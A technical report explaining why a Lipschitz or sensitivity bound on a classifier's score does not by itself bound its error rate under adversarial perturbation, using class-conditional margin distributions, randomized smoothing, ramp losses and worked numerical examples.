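# Why a bound on a classifier's score change does not by itself bound its error rate: the role of class-conditional margins

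## Scores, margins and what a sensitivity bound promises

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as messages into "harmful" and "harmless". Most classifiers in use today compute a number and pick the label from it. A small change to the input shifts the number, sometimes enough to change the label. Since 2013, researchers have repeatedly shown that an attacker can search for such changes, and that they are often too slight for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples.

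Many defences now come with a mathematical proof that the classifier's score cannot move by more than a stated amount as long as the input changes by no more than a stated size. The person running the classifier usually wants to know its error rate, the share of messages it will get wrong while someone is tampering with them. The guarantee alone does not give this rate, because the rate also depends on how many messages score close to the point where the label flips. Harmful messages may be close to that point while harmless ones are well away from it, or the reverse.

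### One filter, five messages

Suppose a filter gives each message x a score s(x), which tends to be higher for harmful content, and flags the message when the score exceeds a threshold t, here set at 2. The margin M is the distance by which the score favours the true label. It equals s(x) − t for a harmful message and t − s(x) for a harmless one. A decision counts as correct when M > 0 and as an error when M ≤ 0. This slightly overcounts errors, because a harmless message scoring exactly t is correctly left unflagged, but it keeps the inequalities simple. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) count errors the same way in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*.

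A neural network with more than two classes computes a vector F(x) of scores, called logits, one per class, and picks the class with the highest score. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) defines the margin as the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest input change under consideration, measured in a stated norm. For images, the usual choices are the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes to all pixels, and the maximum norm, which is the size of the largest change to any pixel. For the filter, we assume that each message is represented as a list of numbers and that distances are Euclidean. The budget should be small enough that no change within it alters the true label. For example, a harmful message with a few altered characters is still harmful.

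The Lipschitz constant L is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs, so |s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ L·‖x − x′‖. The sensitivity bound Δ is a proven upper limit on how far any perturbation within the budget ε can lower the margin. With one score and one threshold, Δ = L·ε. For example, if L = 1 and ε = 0.5, no perturbation within the budget can move the filter's score by more than 0.5.

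With a vector of scores, the bound gains a factor of √2 because the true class's score can fall while a rival's rises. The margin over a rival j is F_y(x) − F_j(x), where y is the true class. It is the inner product of F(x) with a vector of length √2 that has +1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the margin changes by at most √2·‖F(x′) − F(x)‖, which is at most √2·L·ε. This holds for every rival and therefore for the strongest one, so Δ = √2·L·ε. A correctly classified input with margin M therefore keeps its label under every perturbation smaller than M/(√2·L), which is called its certified radius.

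Now give the filter five messages, with Δ = 0.5.

| Message | True label | Score | Margin | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 3.1 | 1.1 | correct, certified |
| B | harmful | 2.3 | 0.3 | correct, not certified |
| C | harmless | 0.6 | 1.4 | correct, certified |
| D | harmless | 1.8 | 0.2 | correct, not certified |
| E | harmless | 2.9 | −0.9 | wrong |

The clean error is the share of unperturbed inputs that the filter gets wrong, which is one in five, or 20%. The certified error is the share with a margin of at most Δ, which is 60% (messages B, D and E). The robust error is the share of inputs that the filter gets wrong somewhere within the perturbation budget, and it lies between the other two. Message E counts towards it because the filter already gets it wrong. Messages B and D count only if some permitted perturbation moves them across the threshold. The table doesn't show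 whether one does, because a proof that the score moves by no more than 0.5 doesn't establish that it moves by as much as 0.3 near message B. Zhang and colleagues define the boundary error as the share of inputs that the filter gets right but that a permitted perturbation can flip. The robust error is the sum of the clean error and the boundary error.

B and D have margins above 0 and at most Δ. This report calls the fraction of a class's inputs in that range the near-threshold share. It is one half for the harmful messages and one third for the harmless ones. Five messages are far too few to conclude anything from this difference, but such differences are why we keep a separate record for each true label. The distribution of M among the inputs of one class is the class-conditional margin distribution.

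### Where the bound comes from

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector (the spectral norm). For ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, it is 1. Multiplying these constants gives a valid L for the whole network with very little computation, but Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, describe the product as typically loose. For example, suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone, and the next halves the first and doubles the second. Each can stretch some vector by a factor of 2, so the product is 4, yet the two layers together stretch no vector by more than 2, because they stretch in different directions. Engineers therefore often build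 every layer to have a constant of at most 1, which ensures that the whole network does too. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks, point out that computing the certificate then takes a single forward pass. The standard attention layers of transformers, the architecture behind language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant, so this method requires modifying them.

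Randomized smoothing averages a network's decisions over random noise without changing the network. For any yes-or-no filter, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input x, and let p(x) be the probability that the filter flags the noisy copy. The smoothed filter flags x when p(x) exceeds one half. Since the noise distributions around two nearby inputs overlap heavily, p cannot change abruptly. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the exact limit on this change. If the likelier answer has probability p_A at x, the worst possible base filter is a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation δ, and the perturbation lowers that probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A).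 With σ = 0.5, the answer is guaranteed not to change within a radius of 0.64 if p_A is 0.9, and within 1.16 if p_A is 0.99. In the terms used above, σ·Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is a score with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and a threshold of 0, so Δ = ε for any base filter. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) does much the same with the smoothed probability that an input is unsafe, using an adjustable threshold instead of one half. Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from many noisy samples, and their guarantee holds with high probability instead of with certainty.

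Bound propagation works on one input at a time. In its simplest form, interval bound propagation, each input coordinate starts as an interval from x − ε to x + ε. A linear layer with weights W and offset b sends the vector of midpoints μ to Wμ + b and the vector of half-widths r to |W|r, where |W| has every weight replaced by its absolute value. An increasing activation function is applied to both ends of each interval. At the last layer, the lower end of the true class's interval minus the highest upper end among the rivals is a lower bound on the margin, and the current margin minus that bound is Δ for this input. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, report that this takes about as much computation as two forward passes. The method is fast, but the intervals do not record how the quantities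 depend on each other. If two hidden units both carry the same value, somewhere between 0.9 and 1.1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0 but the computed interval runs from −0.2 to 0.2. Methods such as DeepPoly and α-CROWN keep linear relations between the layers as well as intervals, which *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes as tighter and slower. Finding the exact minimum of the margin over the whole budget is NP-complete for ReLU networks, as *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes, and is infeasible for large networks.

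However Δ is obtained, it has to be compared with the margin, and a large margin alone is weak evidence that a prediction is stable. Brau and colleagues compared two networks around one image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a margin of only 0.34, but its certified radius was about 0.24, so its prediction was guaranteed to hold at least three times as far from the image.

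### Stable scores, stable decisions, correct decisions

It is easy to slide from "the score barely moves" to "the filter still works", and there are two gaps on the way.

A sensitivity bound limits how much a classifier's score can change, but the decision still jumps when the score crosses the threshold. If two inputs are 0.001 apart, with scores on opposite sides of the threshold, and the decisions are coded as 0 and 1, the ratio of output change to input change is 1,000. That ratio grows without limit as the inputs move closer together while their scores stay on opposite sides. Brau and colleagues therefore remark that no classifier can be Lipschitz unless it gives every input the same label, which is true at least for inputs that vary continuously. People who speak of a "Lipschitz classifier" mean that its score is Lipschitz. A stable score guarantees a stable decision only for inputs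 whose scores are more than Δ from the threshold.

Message E satisfies that condition. Its score of 2.9 can move only between 2.4 and 3.4, so the filter flags it everywhere within the budget, and a certificate of that stability is valid. But the message is harmless, so every one of those decisions is wrong. Brau and colleagues state that a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, but not whether it is correct. Certifying correctness would require the true label, which the filter does not have when it makes the decision. The condition for a decision to be correct throughout the budget is M > Δ, and M, unlike the distance to the threshold, depends on the label.

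Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example of this in *Position*, which argues that certificates are not yet a security measure. Their classifier returns the same class for every input with a smoothed probability of 0.75, so every input gets a certificate. As a filter, it would flag every message and be wrong about every harmless one. A certificate gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different label. Their more practical worry is that an operator can compute one just as well for a message that an attacker has already altered. If someone has pushed a harmful message down to a score of 0.9, the filter will pass it and certify that decision too.

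This objection is fair against anyone who shows users certificates as reassurance. It has less force against error rates from a labelled test set, where the evaluator knows M and counts every wrong decision as an error, even a stable one. The guarantee also applies to the original message. If that message had M > Δ, no alteration within the budget makes the filter err on it. The operator sees only the message that arrives and cannot tell whether the original met this condition, but can estimate how often originals do.

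The sensitivity bound Δ does not determine how often a classifier errs. For a smoothed classifier, Δ depends on the perturbation budget but not on the quality of the underlying network. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with noise level 0.5 was right on about 57% of unperturbed images. It was certifiably right on 37% at a budget of 1.0 and on 19% at a budget of 2.0. Doubling the budget doubled Δ and raised the certified error from 63% to 81%, but neither error rate can be derived from the theorem alone.

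## Why a small score change can flip every decision

Because the classifier applies a threshold to its score, we cannot turn a bound on the score change into a bound on the change in error by multiplying by a constant. An input's error jumps from 0 to 1 as its margin M falls to 0, however little the score changes, so no constant K guarantees that the error changes by at most K times the change in the score.

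*A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) proves that the error rate is not Lipschitz in the scores. The reason is the same as for the decision itself: two score vectors on opposite sides of the boundary can be as close as we like while their errors differ by 1. The paper's main theorem limits how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data, but it applies only to losses that are Lipschitz in the scores, so it does not cover the error rate. It does cover cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise during training, because cross-entropy changes by at most √2 times the Euclidean change in the score vector. A sensitivity bound therefore limits how far an attacker can raise the average cross-entropy, but a tiny rise in cross-entropy can accompany any number of new errors.

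### Two inputs and an almost flat score

Suppose a classifier with score s(x) = 0.01·x and threshold 0 is given two inputs on a line, +1 with a positive label and −1 with a negative one. Both inputs have a margin of 0.01, so the clean error is 0%. The Lipschitz constant is 0.01, so a budget of ε = 1.5 gives a sensitivity bound of Δ = 0.015.

An attacker can move the input +1 to −0.5, which changes its score from 0.01 to −0.005, and can move −1 to 0.5 in the same way. Both decisions are then wrong, so the robust error is 100%. If a sigmoid turns the score into a probability, the average cross-entropy rises only from 0.688 to 0.696.

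Multiplying the score by 100 gives s(x) = x. The Lipschitz constant rises to 1 and Δ to 1.5, which makes the bound look 100 times worse. But the margins also grow by a factor of 100, to 1, and every input keeps its label. The clean error is still 0%, the robust error is still 100%, and the certified radius of both inputs is still 1 (0.01/0.01 before, 1/1 now).

A fair complaint about this example is that the budget is too large. The point 0 lies within 1.5 of both inputs, so no classifier could get both right throughout the budget. A second coordinate removes the problem. Let the positive input be (1, 0.1) and the negative one (−1, −0.1), with a budget of 0.15. The inputs are about 2 apart, so a robust classifier certainly exists. Compare two scores:

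| Score | L | Δ | Margin of each input | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 × first coordinate | 0.01 | 0.0015 | 0.01 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 × second coordinate | 0.01 | 0.0015 | 0.001 | 0% | 100% |

With the second score, lowering the positive input's second coordinate by 0.15 moves that input across the threshold, and raising the negative input's second coordinate by 0.15 does the same for the negative input. With the first score, no permitted change brings either margin below 0.0085. Both classifiers have the same Δ and the same clean error, but within the budget the first never fails and the second can always be made to fail.

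### Any network can be made 1-Lipschitz by division

The factor of 100 was arbitrary. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that if a network has a Lipschitz constant L, dividing all its scores by L gives a network with a constant of 1. The division doesn't change which score is largest, so every decision stays the same, and so do the accuracy and the robustness to attack. As Brau and colleagues note, nearly every feed-forward network without attention layers has some finite L, even if nobody knows its value. Being 1-Lipschitz is therefore a fact about the units of a classifier's score and doesn't indicate how often the classifier errs.

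The relevant quantity is the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant L. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) bases its robustness theorem on this ratio, using a local Lipschitz constant that holds only near the input. A network with L = 1 and margins near zero has valid but tiny certificates, which Brau and colleagues call "certifiable but useless".

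Dividing the score by L also doesn't correct a poor estimate of L. If the true Lipschitz constant is 5 but the product of the layers' constants gives 500, making the score provably 1-Lipschitz means dividing it by 500. The margins shrink by the same factor, so the certified radii are a hundredth of what the true constant would justify.

Ordinary training rescales scores too. Béthune and colleagues use cross-entropy to train a linear score on the inputs +1 and −1 used above. Once the score separates the two inputs, a steeper slope always lowers the loss, so the slope grows without limit while the decisions stay the same. They saw something similar in a small image network trained on handwritten digits. Over 25 epochs (passes through the training data), the spectral norm of its weights grew fivefold, while its accuracy on held-out digits stayed at around 99%.

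### Fitting random labels with a 1-Lipschitz network

A limit on the score's slope does not rule out highly irregular decision boundaries. Suppose a finite set of inputs has any positive and negative labels, provided that no input has both. Let the score at x be half the difference between its distance to the nearest negative input and its distance to the nearest positive one. Each distance changes by at most as much as x moves, so their difference changes by at most twice as much, and half the difference is 1-Lipschitz. The score is positive at every positive input, where the second distance is 0, and negative at every negative input, where the first is 0. It therefore fits every label, with a margin at each input of half the distance to the nearest input with the opposite label.

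Béthune and colleagues showed that a trained network can do this as well. They took CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and replaced every label with a random one, so nothing in a picture could help predict its label. Their network had two layers of 1,024 units with orthogonal weight matrices, which do not stretch any vector, followed by a normalised output layer. It used an activation function that sorts values in pairs instead of ReLU. They trained it for 250 epochs without augmenting the images.

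The network reached 99.96% accuracy on the random labels it was trained on, but 1% on held-out images, the accuracy expected from guessing among 100 categories.

Béthune and colleagues trained the network with two losses, cross-entropy and HKR. HKR rewards large margins and heavily penalizes margins below a set value. They then counted the training images that were provably classified "correctly" under every perturbation of Euclidean norm up to 36/255 (about 0.14), and did the same for 72/255 (about 0.28).

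| Training loss | Upper bound on L | Accuracy on the training labels | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.002 | 99.9% | 38.2% | 2.1% |
| HKR | 1.002 | 99.8% | 91% | 19% |

For a given budget, Δ is the same in both rows, and the clean errors differ by 0.1 percentage points. Yet at the smaller budget, the certified error is about 62% for one network and 9% for the HKR network, which has larger margins at the training images. This difference in margins can't be determined from Δ or the clean error. On held-out images, the certified accuracy was 0% for both networks. Béthune and colleagues conclude that constraining the Lipschitz constant does not necessarily reduce accuracy or increase robustness.

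They also connect the jump at the threshold to a problem in learning theory. The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. This dimension is infinite for classifiers that threshold a 1-Lipschitz score, so more training data does not in general bring the training error and the test error together. It becomes finite if the classifier must abstain whenever its score is within some m > 0 of the threshold. I would not rely on this for images, because the upper limit they prove grows like (3/m)ⁿ, where n is the number of input dimensions, and a small colour photograph has thousands of them.

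### Temperature and the sigmoid

Many classifiers report a probability instead of a raw score. They divide the raw scores, called logits, by a temperature T and then apply a sigmoid or, for more than two classes, a softmax. Engineers often choose T after training so that the reported probabilities match how often the classifier is right, a procedure called temperature scaling.

Dividing the scores by a temperature T is the same operation as dividing them by the Lipschitz constant L. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) shows that the margin becomes M/T and the Lipschitz constant becomes L/T, so T cancels from the certified radius. Temperature scaling can therefore correct a classifier's stated confidence, but it cannot make the classifier more robust.

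Constraining L during training is different because it changes what the network learns. Chiron and colleagues trained networks under a range of constraints and found the best match between confidence and accuracy at L ≈ 32. When they instead rescaled the logits of a finished 1-Lipschitz network, the best factor was only about 1.85. They attribute the gap mainly to the 1-Lipschitz network's much lower accuracy.

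The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), can make a classifier look stable when its scores have only been rescaled. Its slope is p(1 − p), where p is its output, so the slope is at most 1/4. If the logit is divided by a temperature T before the sigmoid is applied, a logit change of at most Δ changes the probability by at most Δ/(4T). With T = 100, a logit that falls from 2 to −2 lowers the probability from 0.505 to 0.495. This change would be hard to see on a chart of probabilities, but it flips the decision when the threshold is one half.

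Low temperatures can mislead in the opposite way. The sigmoid is almost flat near 0 and 1, so large changes in the logit barely change the probability. Suppose an operator flags messages only when the probability exceeds 0.999. A fall from 0.9999 to 0.998 looks negligible, but the logit falls from about 9.2 to 6.2 and the message is no longer flagged. Stating Δ and the margin in the same units, both as logits or both as probabilities, avoids this problem.

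This matters for any sensitivity measure based only on output probabilities. *Margin and Consistency Supervision* defines local sensitivity as the average change in a classifier's probabilities, summed over the classes, when random noise disturbs the input. Reducing this sensitivity during training is sensible, and the method pairs it with a term for the margin. If sensitivity is the only target, raising the temperature can drive it towards zero, because all the probabilities then approach the same value. The measure also averages over random noise, so it may not reflect the effect of a disturbance that an attacker chooses deliberately.

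Temperature can distort the results of a robustness test as well as a chart. Most attacks on a classifier use the gradient of its loss to find a damaging change, and a badly chosen temperature can make that gradient almost zero. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, found that text classifiers with extremely miscalibrated confidence appeared more robust because the attacks could no longer search effectively. When the attacker recalibrated the temperature first, the search worked again and the apparent gain disappeared. They recommend that anyone testing robustness do the same.

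### Drawing the label at random

One way to avoid this problem is to remove the jump in the decision that causes it. Suppose the filter's score p(x) lies between 0 and 1, and the filter flags a message x with probability p(x). If a message scores 0.8, the filter flags it 80% of the time.

The chance of an error is then 1 − p(x) for a harmful message and p(x) for a harmless one. If no perturbation within the budget changes p by more than Δ, none can raise the chance of an error by more than Δ, whichever label is the true one. Averaging over all messages gives

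expected robust error ≤ expected clean error + Δ.

No margin appears in this inequality, because the chance of an error is now a linear function of the score. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) prove the inequality for any number of labels in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*. They measure the change in a classifier's output by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of labels. With two labels, this distance is the size of the change in p.

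They also show how to build such a classifier from an ordinary network by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input and returning the network's answer. A perturbation of size ε then changes the distribution of answers by at most 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1. On CIFAR-10, they report clean accuracy above 82% and guaranteed accuracy of 45% against Euclidean perturbations of size 0.5.

The additive bound is often loose. If σ equals the budget ε, it adds 38 percentage points, so an expected clean error of 1% guarantees only that the error stays below about 39%. Cohen and colleagues' formula for the worst case under Gaussian noise gives a tighter bound. An input with error probability e can reach at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) + ε/σ). This expression is concave in e, so the same formula also bounds the average error over all inputs, and the 1% can rise to at most about 9%.

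Randomised decisions sometimes make the filter err on inputs where a fixed threshold would not. In the two-point example, let p(x) = 0.5 + 0.01·x. A threshold at one half gives a clean error of 0%, while a random draw gives 49%, because p is only 0.51 at the positive input and 0.49 at the negative one. The attack raises the random draw's error by 1.5 points to 50.5%, as the bound allows. The guarantee therefore holds even though the classifier's accuracy is close to chance with or without the attack.

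A flatter score makes this worse, because a small L keeps Δ small but forces errors on nearby inputs with different labels. For a harmful input x and a harmless input z, the two error probabilities add up to 1 − (p(x) − p(z)), which is at least 1 − L·‖x − z‖. In the extreme case, a classifier that ignores its input and picks labels uniformly at random has Δ = 0. Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that such a classifier is very robust and completely inaccurate, and that their theorem controls the trade-off without removing it.

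A second, practical problem is that the inequality assumes the attacker chooses the perturbation before the draw and gets only one attempt. If the filter catches a harmful message 95% of the time and makes a new draw for each attempt, someone who sends the message 20 times has a 64% chance of getting it through at least once. Randomized smoothing avoids both problems by taking the majority answer over many noisy copies. But a majority vote is a threshold at one half, so a small score change can again flip the decision, and the error rate again depends on the margins.

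### Replacing the error with a ramp

The other repair keeps the decision as it is and changes how we count errors. Choose a width γ > 0 and define the ramp loss, which is 1 when M ≤ 0, 1 − M/γ when 0 < M < γ, and 0 when M ≥ γ. Gonon and colleagues use this loss to get around the failure they proved for the error rate.

The ramp loss is never smaller than the error, since it equals 1 wherever the error does and is at least 0 elsewhere. Its slope is never steeper than 1/γ. A perturbation within the budget lowers the margin by at most Δ, so it raises the ramp loss by at most Δ/γ. If the perturbation causes an error, the ramp loss at the perturbed input is 1, which means that it was at least 1 − Δ/γ before. Averaging over all inputs gives

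robust error ≤ mean ramp loss + Δ/γ.

Here the mean ramp loss is the average over unperturbed inputs, so an evaluator can compute it from labelled data. Rescaling the score and γ by the same factor changes nothing.

A wide ramp (large γ) makes Δ/γ small but assigns a loss to correctly classified inputs with margins below γ. As γ shrinks, the mean ramp loss approaches the clean error, but Δ/γ grows without limit. In the first two-point example, where both margins are 0.01 and Δ is 0.015, the robust error is 100%, so no choice of γ gives a bound below 100%.

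Gonon and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they used the ramp to bound the error on new data. Their bound has a second term that also shrinks as γ grows. For standard networks trained on ImageNet, the largest margin on any training image was about 30. A ramp wider than that assigns some loss to every image, and at any smaller width the second term was far too large, so no γ gave an informative bound.

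Even when the ramp bound is informative, it can be well above the true robust error. The score that used the first coordinate has margins of 0.01, with Δ = 0.0015. The best choice is γ = 0.01, which gives a mean ramp loss of 0 and a bound of 15%. Comparing the margins directly with Δ proves that the robust error is 0%, since both inputs have margins larger than Δ.

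## Converting a score bound into an error bound

The ramp loss and the random label both avoid the jump at the threshold, one by counting errors differently and the other by deciding differently. Neither is necessary if we know the distribution of the margins. Let M be an input's margin, and let M* be the lowest margin that any perturbation within the budget can give it. Leaving the input alone is a permitted perturbation, so M* is at most M. The sensitivity bound guarantees that M* is at least M − Δ. Therefore

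M − Δ ≤ M* ≤ M.

The filter errs on the input somewhere within the budget exactly when M* ≤ 0. If M ≤ 0, then M* ≤ 0 as well, so every clean error is also a robust error. If M > Δ, then M* > 0, so the input cannot become an error. Taking the share of inputs in each case gives

P(M ≤ 0) ≤ robust error ≤ P(M ≤ Δ).

The left end is the clean error and the right end is the certified error. The only assumption about the data or the classifier is that Δ is a valid bound.

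To bring in the classes, write π_y for the share of inputs whose true label is y (the class's prior). The certified error is then a weighted sum:

P(M ≤ Δ) = Σ_y π_y · P(M ≤ Δ | y) = clean error + Σ_y π_y · P(0 < M ≤ Δ | y).

The last probability is the near-threshold share of class y. In the five-message example, two fifths of the messages are harmful, with a near-threshold share of one half, and three fifths are harmless, with a near-threshold share of one third. Each class adds 20 percentage points to the clean error of 20%, for the certified error of 60% found earlier by counting.

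If the classifier picks its label at random, using the score as the probability, an attack can raise the expected error by at most Δ. If it uses a fixed threshold, an attack can raise the error by at most the share of inputs whose margins fall in a band of width Δ next to the threshold. When the bound varies by input, as it does with bound propagation, the same argument works if we compare each margin with that input's own Δ.

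### An example with Gaussian margins

Suppose the margins in both classes are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation 1, and let Δ = 0.5. The clean error is Φ(−μ) and the certified error is Φ(0.5 − μ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

| Mean margin μ | Clean error | Near-threshold share | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.5% | 0.62% |
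| 1 | 15.9% | 15% | 30.9% |
| 0.25 | 40.1% | 20% | 59.9% |

With the same bound on the score change, the error rises by half a percentage point in one row and 20 points in another. The near-threshold share is largest at μ = 0.25, because the band from 0 to 0.5 is then centred on the mean, where the distribution is densest.

Half a point is small in absolute terms, but it more than quadruples the error rate. A filter with μ = 3 that handles a million messages a day makes about 1,350 mistakes without an attack. If an attacker can perturb every message, the guaranteed limit is about 6,200. Certifying an error below 1% at this Δ requires a mean margin of at least 2.83, where the clean error is about 0.24%.

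The class priors do not matter here because both classes have the same margin distribution, but they do matter when one class has smaller margins than the other.

### Inputs near the threshold that cannot cross it

The certified error can be well above the true robust error, because an attacker cannot necessarily push an input with a small margin across the decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues call the part of the robust error that an attack adds to the clean error the boundary error. It is the share of inputs that are correctly classified but lie within a distance ε of the decision boundary. That distance is measured between inputs, whereas the near-threshold share depends on distances between scores.

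An input within ε of the boundary has a margin of at most Δ, because the score can change by at most Δ over that distance. The boundary error is therefore at most the sum of the near-threshold shares, each weighted by its class's prior. But an input with a small margin can still be far from the boundary if the score is nearly flat around it.

Message B has a margin of 0.3. If the score is constant within the budget around B, no permitted perturbation can flip the decision. The bound Δ = 0.5 is still valid, and may be the best possible one for the filter as a whole, because the score can be steep elsewhere. If the score falls linearly at the maximum rate from B towards the threshold, three fifths of the budget is enough to flip the decision. Both outcomes are also possible for message D. The robust error of the five messages can therefore be 20% or 60% with the same margins and the same Δ,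 so neither end of the interval can be improved without more information about the score.

In a toy example from Zhang and colleagues, the upper end is exact. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the line is cut into strips of width ε whose labels alternate. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has a clean error of 0% and a boundary error of 100%, while one that always answers "positive" has a clean error of 50% and a boundary error of 0%. Any Lipschitz score that gets the strips right must pass through the threshold at every border. No input is more than ε from a border, so every margin is at most Δ, however steep or flat the score is. The near-threshold share is 100% in both classes. (The budget here is large enough to reach inputs with a different true label, which the filter's budget is not supposed to be.)

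The two quantities also agree for a linear score when L is its exact slope, because an attacker can always lower the margin at rate L by moving straight towards the boundary. Brau and colleagues describe a more general family, signed distance classifiers, whose score equals the distance to the decision boundary, with a sign that shows which side the input is on. For these classifiers, the certificate equals the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

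For ordinary networks, the certified radius is far smaller than the smallest successful attack. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* splits this gap into three factors. The computed Lipschitz constant may exceed the true one, the true constant may exceed the steepest slope near the input, and the score may not fall at that slope all the way to the boundary. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated each factor for a small image network, trained once in the ordinary way and once with their method, which pushes margins above the sensitivity bound.

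| Training | Computed L against true L | True L against local L | Local certificate against attack found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.9 | 1.13 | 1.82 |
| Lipschitz-margin | 1.42 | 1.02 | 1.15 |

The product of the factors is about 82 for the ordinary network and 1.7 for the other. Nearly all of the ordinary network's gap comes from the calculation of L. Its median certified radius was 0.012, while the attack needed a median perturbation of 0.97. At a budget of 0.1, more than half of its inputs would count as certified errors, although the attack needed a perturbation almost ten times that size to succeed on the typical input.

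These factors are estimates. Tsuzuku and colleagues used the steepest gradients they could find in place of the true constants, which may be higher, and their attack may have missed smaller perturbations. Either error would make the certificates look looser than they are.

An attack can also narrow the interval by raising its lower limit. Every input that it flips is a proven robust error, so the share of inputs misclassified under attack is a better lower limit than the clean error. On photographs of house numbers, a larger network from *Lipschitz-Margin Training* had a clean error of 3.6%. An attack with perturbations of size 0.5 raised its error to 44.9%, which is therefore a lower limit on its robust error at that size.

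### The constants 2 and √2

With more than two classes, the margin depends on two scores that can change at the same time. If a proof limits the change in each score to *a*, the true class's score can fall by *a* and a rival's can rise by *a*, so Δ = 2*a*. A smaller constant is valid only if something prevents these two changes from happening together.

A Lipschitz bound on the whole score vector does prevent it. When the Euclidean length of the change is at most L·ε, no single score can change by more than L·ε, so the rule above gives Δ = 2·L·ε. This value is valid but larger than necessary, because if the true-class score falls by the full L·ε, no rival's score can rise.

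The Cauchy–Schwarz argument given earlier lowers the constant to √2. Kalita and Singh (2026) use it in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* to prove, slightly more generally, that if a perturbation changes the score vector by d and flips the label, then M ≤ √2·‖d‖. Since ‖d‖ is at most L·ε, this gives Δ = √2·L·ε.

Suppose the vector of scores changes by a Euclidean length of 0.5. If the true class's score falls by 0.3 and a rival's rises by 0.4, the margin drops by 0.7. The margin can drop by at most √2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.707, which happens when the true class's score falls by as much as the rival's rises, so the factor √2 cannot be lowered either. A factor of 2 would allow a drop of 1.

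The inequality M ≤ √2·‖d‖ holds for the change that any particular perturbation causes, so in a statistical (conformal) version of the certificate, Kalita and Singh can replace L·ε with measured changes.

The Lipschitz constant L gives a bound of min(1, 2·L·ε/M) on the probability that a prediction with margin M flips, but this bound adds nothing to the ordinary certificate. When M is at most 2·L·ε, the bound equals 1, which is uninformative. When M is larger, the bound declines smoothly as M grows, but the certificate already proves that the probability is 0.

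The constant also depends on the norm. In Brau and colleagues' general certificate, inputs and scores share an ℓ_p norm and the constant is 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. This gives 1 for the sum of absolute changes, √2 for the Euclidean norm, and 2 for the maximum norm, which agrees with the rule for scores that each move by at most a.

Using the wrong constant visibly changes the error bound. In the Gaussian example with μ = 1, suppose L·ε = 0.5 for the whole score vector. The correct sensitivity bound is then √2 · 0.5 ≈ 0.707, and the certified error is 38.5%. Omitting the √2 gives 30.9%, which is unproven, and replacing it with 2 gives 50%, which is valid but needlessly high. A network with two outputs also needs the √2. The simpler Δ = L·ε applies when L is the constant of the single score that the filter compares with its threshold.

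Even √2·L is sometimes too pessimistic, because some pairs of classes are harder to swap than others. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* gives a tighter bound for networks whose last layer is linear. If w_y is the last layer's weight row for class y, and L_sub is a Lipschitz constant for everything before that layer, the lead of y over j can fall by at most L_sub·‖w_y − w_j‖·ε. Suppose L_sub = 1 and the two rows are (3, 1) and (3, −1). The last layer can stretch a vector by a factor of up to 4.24, so the general rule gives Δ = 6ε. The difference between the rows has length 2, so the refined rule gives 2ε. The refined bound is smaller because much of the layer's sensitivity comes from the first coordinate, which changes both scores equally and does not affect the margin.

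When the bound differs between pairs of classes, an input is certified only if its margin over every rival class exceeds the bound for that pair. The rival that fails this test may not be the one with the highest score. The sensitivity bound can also differ between true classes, which is another reason to treat their error rates separately.

### Certified accuracy as a curve of margins

Brau and colleagues write the certified robust accuracy of a Lipschitz network as

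CRA(ε) = P(M > √2·L·ε).

Certified accuracy is one minus the certified error. Since L is fixed once the network is trained, raising the budget ε moves the cut-off along the margin distribution. A published curve of certified accuracy against ε therefore shows how the margins are distributed, in units of input distance. The drop from the clean accuracy to any point on the curve is the near-threshold share at that budget, averaged over the classes.

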